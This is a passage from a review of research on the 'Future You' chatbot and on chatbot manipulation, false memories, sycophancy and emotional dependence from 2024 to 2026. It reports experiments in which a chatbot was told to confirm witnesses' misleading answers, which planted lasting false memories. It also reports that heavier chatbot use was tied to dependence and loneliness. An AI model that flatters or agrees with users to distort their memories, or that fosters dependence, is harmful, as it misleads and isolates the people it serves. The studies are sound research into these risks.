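After the conversation, participants in the 2025 trial rated how engaging, realistic, trustworthy and persuasive the chatbot was. Persuasiveness had the strongest correlation with gains in continuity, at 0.39, which means the two shared about 15 percent of their variance. The correlations for realism and engagement were 0.35 and 0.32.

If people feel closer to their future because they find the character persuasive, the effect may not depend on whether its invented life story is plausible or its advice is good. An older self designed to sell a pension could work just as well. This complicates the hopeful reading, which is that a convincing character works and designers should therefore make it more convincing.

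The researchers recommend that systems meant to influence behaviour should prioritise realism and engagement, but they also ask when a conversation with such a system stops helping people explore who they are and becomes "algorithmic manipulation of identity narratives". They answer that users should keep the sense that the imagined future comes from their own reflection. This is a weak safeguard because a very persuasive character might steer users while leaving that sense intact.

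The correlation is too weak as evidence to settle the matter. People gave both ratings at the end of the session, so those who felt closer to their future may have called the chatbot persuasive for that reason. Cheerful people may also rate everything highly. The researchers describe the link as operating within conditions, but a correlation of 0.39 among 23 people would not be statistically significant, so they must have pooled the groups. The paper also inconsistently reports that realism goes with more relaxation in one place (a correlation of 0.30) and with less in another (−0.31). The trial did not test whether the older self changed anyone's mind on a particular question. An experiment could do so by having some older selves praise a choice the user had not mentioned, then counting how many users came to favour it.

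### Whether the effects last

Pataranutaporn and colleagues summarise two projects in which other teams built future selves with language models. In studies of Future Me, a mobile chatbot for young people's wellbeing, 85 percent of users valued its clear goal-setting and non-judgmental manner, but half found its replies formulaic at moments of high stress. In *Letters from Future Self*, young adults exploring careers wrote to a future self and a language model answered. They found this more engaging than writing both sides themselves. Letters and live chat worked about equally well, which fits the finding that format matters little.

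There is much less evidence on how long the effects last. Studies of the exercises that preceded Future You followed participants for a month after the letter exercise and a week after the virtual-reality one. A pilot trial of a smartphone app that showed people an aged version of themselves found signs of greater concern for the future three months later, but Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe these only as trends.

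The most useful study of repeated use is about exercise. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*, put participants' faces on videos of fitter people doing crunches and wall-sits (holding a seated position against a wall). Participants watched the videos before exercising each day. In a one-week study of 28 people, the video group improved more than the control group at crunches but not reliably at wall-sits. A third group heard encouragement in a clone of their own voice and showed no measurable benefit. Many people in that group found the recordings funny or distracting.

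He and colleagues then ran the video and control conditions for four weeks with 31 people, 18 of whom had been in the first study. The video group kept its higher level of performance, but its improvement slowed after two weeks. In interviews, people described getting used to the videos, though some had by then adopted the fitter self as their own goal. This is encouraging because it suggests a nudge can still have an effect after its novelty fades. But only 15 people were still active at the end. The control group also saw no daily video, so the benefit may have come from watching anyone do the exercise well, regardless of whose face was shown.

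*CyberSelf* (2026) describes almost the reverse of Future You. The user puts on a headset and gives advice to a double with their own face and voice, which talks about the user's current problem. In a single-session study, 24 people tried this with text only, with voice, and with the full double. Their mood, hope and anxiety improved in all three versions, generally most with the full double. But the study had no condition without a conversation, and the researchers had asked participants to immerse themselves in their distress before the first measurement, so some recovery was likely even without one.

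Twelve other people, mostly PhD students and all but one of them men, used the full version of *CyberSelf* once a week for a month. They felt better after every session, and their scores after sessions tended to rise from week to week. The researchers call the benefits sustainable and cumulative, but they had no control group, and scores at the start of each session went up and down. The evidence that the fourth conversation still improved people's mood is therefore stronger than the evidence that improvements lasted between sessions.

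The evidence on Future You covers only the first few minutes after the chat. Pataranutaporn and colleagues call for longer studies. These would need to look for harm as well as benefit, because people may respond differently to a chatbot once using it becomes a habit. For instance, in a four-week trial of ChatGPT that Maes's group ran with OpenAI, the early advantages of voice over text faded with prolonged use.

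## Evidence on manipulation and dependence, 2024 to 2026

While Maes's group was testing Future You, many of the same researchers were studying how chatbots can mislead people or make them dependent. The experiments on misleading people are mostly about memory, which is relevant to Future You because its older self recounts invented memories.

### False memories from chatbots and edited images

The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus showed decades ago that a leading question can change what a witness remembers. She worked with Maes's group to test whether a chatbot makes this worse. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a crime, then assigned each person to a control condition, a survey, a chatbot with a fixed script or a chatbot run by a language model. Five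 of the questions were misleading, including one that implied the robbers had come by car when they had walked. The researchers told the language model to agree with people's answers and reinforce them, so if someone accepted that there was a car, the model confirmed it.

The language-model chatbot produced more than three times as many immediate false memories as the control condition and 1.7 times as many as the survey. It misled people in 36.4 percent of their responses. A week later the number of false memories had not fallen, and people were still more confident in them than the control group was in theirs. The chatbot was deliberately set up to mislead people by agreeing with them, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an ordinary chatbot plants a false memory by accident.

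In *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested a situation closer to everyday use. After 180 people read an article, some read an honest or misleading summary of it, others discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, and the rest did neither. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more.

AI-altered images and videos can also give people false memories. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), Pataranutaporn, Loftus and colleagues showed 200 people a set of images and, after an unrelated task, a second set. Depending on the group, the second set contained the same images, AI-edited versions, or AI-generated videos made from either the originals or the edited versions. People who saw videos of edited images had 2.05 times as many false recollections as those who saw the originals again, and their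 confidence in them was 1.19 times as high.

None of this shows that Future You gives people false memories. In all three experiments, people could misremember a real video, article or picture, whereas Future You describes events, such as retirement, that haven't happened yet and so can't be misremembered. Future You also tells users beforehand that they are talking to a simulation, and the misleading chatbots gave no such warning.

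When the older self looks back on the user's real low point, the language model might add a reconciliation or a supportive teacher. The user is then in much the same position as the witness who was told about the car, because a friendly conversation partner is confirming a plausible detail about a real event. The researchers could test whether users absorb such details by asking them to describe their low point again a week after the chat and counting the details that came from the model.

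The invented future might also change what people expect. Someone who hears a detailed account of a happy teaching career may come to think such a career is more likely, without mistaking the account for a memory. The false-memory experiments did not measure expectations, so they only give a reason to study whether this happens.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The group's largest study of dependence was a trial it ran with OpenAI, where four of the paper's eleven authors worked. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation. Some participants chose their own topics, while others received a daily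 prompt that was either personal, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, or non-personal, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

The researchers measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Emotional dependence means feeling a need for the chatbot and distress when separated from it. Problematic use is excessive or compulsive use that harms the user's life.

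People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the month, socialised less and showed more problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the assignment required, and the heaviest user averaged 27.65 minutes.

The direction of these links is clear, but their size is hard to judge because Fang and colleagues report the coefficients without units. The coefficient for dependence is 0.10. If that means points per extra minute of daily use, someone who chatted ten minutes longer each day would score a whole point higher on a five-point scale, which is a lot. If it is standardised, someone one standard deviation above average in daily use would score only a tenth of a standard deviation higher, which is very little.

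The trial also can't show that the extra minutes caused the harm. The researchers randomly assigned the mode and topic, but participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result, and adjusting for loneliness at the start would not correct for this.

The other limit is that everyone in the trial used a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and also socialised slightly less. Without a group that did not use a chatbot, the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT contributed to either change, and the researchers mention holidays and the season as possible causes.

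The personal conversations are the closest of the three kinds to Future You. In the March 2025 version of the paper, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own (a coefficient of 0.03) but less dependent on the chatbot (−0.06). Both differences were small, and both faded among people who talked for longer. Daily questions about their lives may have drawn people's attention to what was missing, and a set exercise may have felt less like company than a chat about anything.

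But in the revised version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, the researchers detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions, so both the result for personal topics and the early advantage of voice over text are in doubt. The link with voluntary use remains, as does a finding that people who trusted the chatbot more, or were more drawn to it socially, tended to be more dependent on it.

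Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being*, combined the trial with data from ChatGPT's ordinary users and found that very high use was associated with more signs of dependence in both. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges, so an average over all users can hide problems among a few of them.

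### Does chatbot use cause loneliness?

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (*p* = 0.03), and the two-week group saw more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

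This causal evidence comes from people who mostly used ChatGPT for work and practical questions. Only 3.2 percent of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as a recipe. A chatbot may therefore make people a little lonelier, even if it offers no companionship, by removing reasons to talk to someone.

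The effect is small, though, and emotional state and general wellbeing did not change. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26 percent) than the two-week group (14 percent), probably because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the others less than $6. Zhao and colleagues report similar results after correcting for this. Participants also knew which group they were in, and some may have made an effort to see friends because they had agreed to give up AI. An OpenAI grant paid the participants, one author now works at Google DeepMind, and another held internships at Microsoft and Apple in 2026. Any bias from these ties would probably have worked against the result.

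The heaviest daily users did not gain the most from stopping, which fits poorly with a causal reading of the ChatGPT trial. If long daily sessions make people lonely, those users should have gained the most. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer gained more. Daily time was self-reported, which could hide a real link, but the result suggests that years spent building a habit may matter more than minutes of use per day.

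Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, describes another large experiment. The research network CESifo followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks and found that talking to a chatbot can leave people lonelier even if they feel good about the conversation.

One would most expect dependence on companion chatbots, and the evidence on them covers a longer period but is weaker. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with fictional characters, romantic partners and simulated therapists. About a year later, 439 of them answered again. The researchers work at four universities, and four of the researchers also worked on the experiment in stopping AI use.

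People who used the service intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and they later used it more for companionship. Those who were more engaged with chatbots at the follow-up spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. These links are modest, with correlation-like coefficients between engagement and time with people of −0.14 to −0.17. Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbots displace time with people, which lowers wellbeing. But the follow-up survey measured engagement, time with people and wellbeing at once, so unhappy people could instead be withdrawing from others and turning to Character.AI. Engagement a year earlier did not by itself predict later wellbeing once the researchers accounted for people's initial wellbeing and their engagement at the follow-up.

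### An app that helped

Repeated use is not always associated with worse outcomes. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Flourish, an app in which a chatbot named Sunnie asks students how they feel and suggests an exercise. The researchers randomly assigned 486 students at two universities and a community college to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks or to wait. By the end, the app group reported 0.33 standard deviations more positive emotion than the waiting group. Loneliness fell in both groups, slightly faster in the app group. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly.

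These results call for caution. Two authors work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares. Students on the waiting list received nothing new, so the benefit may come from taking part in something rather than from the chatbot. The *p*-values for the six main improvements lie between 0.02 and 0.05, so several might not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of outcomes.

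Still, the app's design may explain why it had better results than daily chatting. Students used it for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week, roughly half or less of the average in the ChatGPT trial. Sunnie also encourages users to do things such as compliment a friend or have a proper conversation. If chatbots do harm by replacing time with other people, one that spends a few minutes encouraging such contact should do less harm. A trial comparing Flourish with and without the social exercises could test this.

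### Where Future You fits

| | Length of use | Built-in ending | Who the chatbot plays | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future You trials | One session | Optional exit after 16 messages (2024 system) | The user, aged 60 in the 2024 system | Mood, motivation, future self-continuity |
| Fang and colleagues | 28 days, at least 5 minutes a day | None | A general assistant | Loneliness, socialising, dependence, problematic use |
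| Zhao and colleagues | Established daily users, who then stopped | None | A general assistant | Loneliness, social contact, wellbeing |
| Zhang and colleagues | About a year | None | Characters, partners, mentors | Wellbeing, time with people |
| Cachia and colleagues | Six weeks, at least twice a week | Chat leads to an exercise | A wellbeing coach | Emotion, loneliness, belonging, symptoms |

In the Future You trials, people felt closer to their older selves a few minutes after a chat. The other studies examine effects on people's social lives over weeks or months. The same chatbot can help in the short term and do harm over time, because each conversation may be pleasant and useful while the habit replaces something better.

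One session can't show that regular use is safe, because dependence takes time to form. Fang and colleagues first measured dependence after participants had used the chatbot for a week, and the average was still only 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1. A ten-minute trial of almost anything would find no dependence. It would also miss the minority who come back every day, who are most at risk.

Future You's exit button should help to limit dependence, and people have less reason to discuss their life at 60 every day than to ask for help with an email. Other features could encourage dependence. The older self has the user's face, has been told about the worst thing that has happened to them, and says that everything worked out. An anxious person might well return to it for reassurance before each decision. Maes's group could test this by randomly assigning people to no sessions, one session or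 daily sessions for a month, then measuring loneliness and dependence in all three groups. This design would avoid both weaknesses of the ChatGPT trial.

### Turkle's objection

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, has argued for years that machines should not simulate intimacy at all. In *Alone Together* (2011), she wrote that a machine can act as if it cares without caring, and that people who get used to companionship without the demands of friendship may lose patience with real friends. A more convincing performance of care makes this problem worse, so better design does not answer her objection.

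The best reply from the group's work is that Future You is openly a simulation, meant to change how people relate to their own later lives, and not a friend. Nobody can talk to their future 60-year-old self, so the chatbot doesn't replace a real person the way a simulated girlfriend might.

This answers much of the objection but not all of it. The older self still talks warmly about children it never raised, and users may respond to the warmth rather than to the thought of their own future. The chat could also replace a conversation with a real person. Someone who wants to teach biology could talk to a retired biology teacher, who would know what the job was like and might mention the bad years. No trial has compared Future You with such a conversation. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, a related study from UBC, reports that first-year students who texted another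 student became less lonely, while a chatbot designed as an ideal supportive friend did no better than keeping a journal.

### Showing a chatbot's traits in advance

In *Neural Transparency*, Pataranutaporn, Karny and Baez built an interface to warn people what a chatbot will be like. It predicts traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree) from the chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions that give it a character.

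To find a trait inside a language model, the researchers give the model two opposite prompts, for example one that calls for flattery and one that forbids it, and record the model's internal activity under each as a long list of numbers. Subtracting one list from the other gives a direction *v* that stands for the trait. For a new prompt, they record the activity *a* at its last token (a word or part of a word) and calculate how far it points in that direction:

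*a* · *v* / ‖*v*‖

They then rescale the scores so that traits are comparable and draw them as a circular chart, which people can see before the conversation starts.

In an online study, some people designed a chatbot with the chart and others without it. Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse, so designers do need a tool of this kind. But the chart did not change how people revised their chatbots. It increased their trust, which is a doubtful benefit because Fang and colleagues found more dependence among people who trusted the chatbot more. Participants were also designing the chatbots themselves, whereas users of Future You meet a character that someone else has designed. A study of those users should test whether seeing a high score for sycophancy makes them give less weight to an older self who tells them that their plans worked out.
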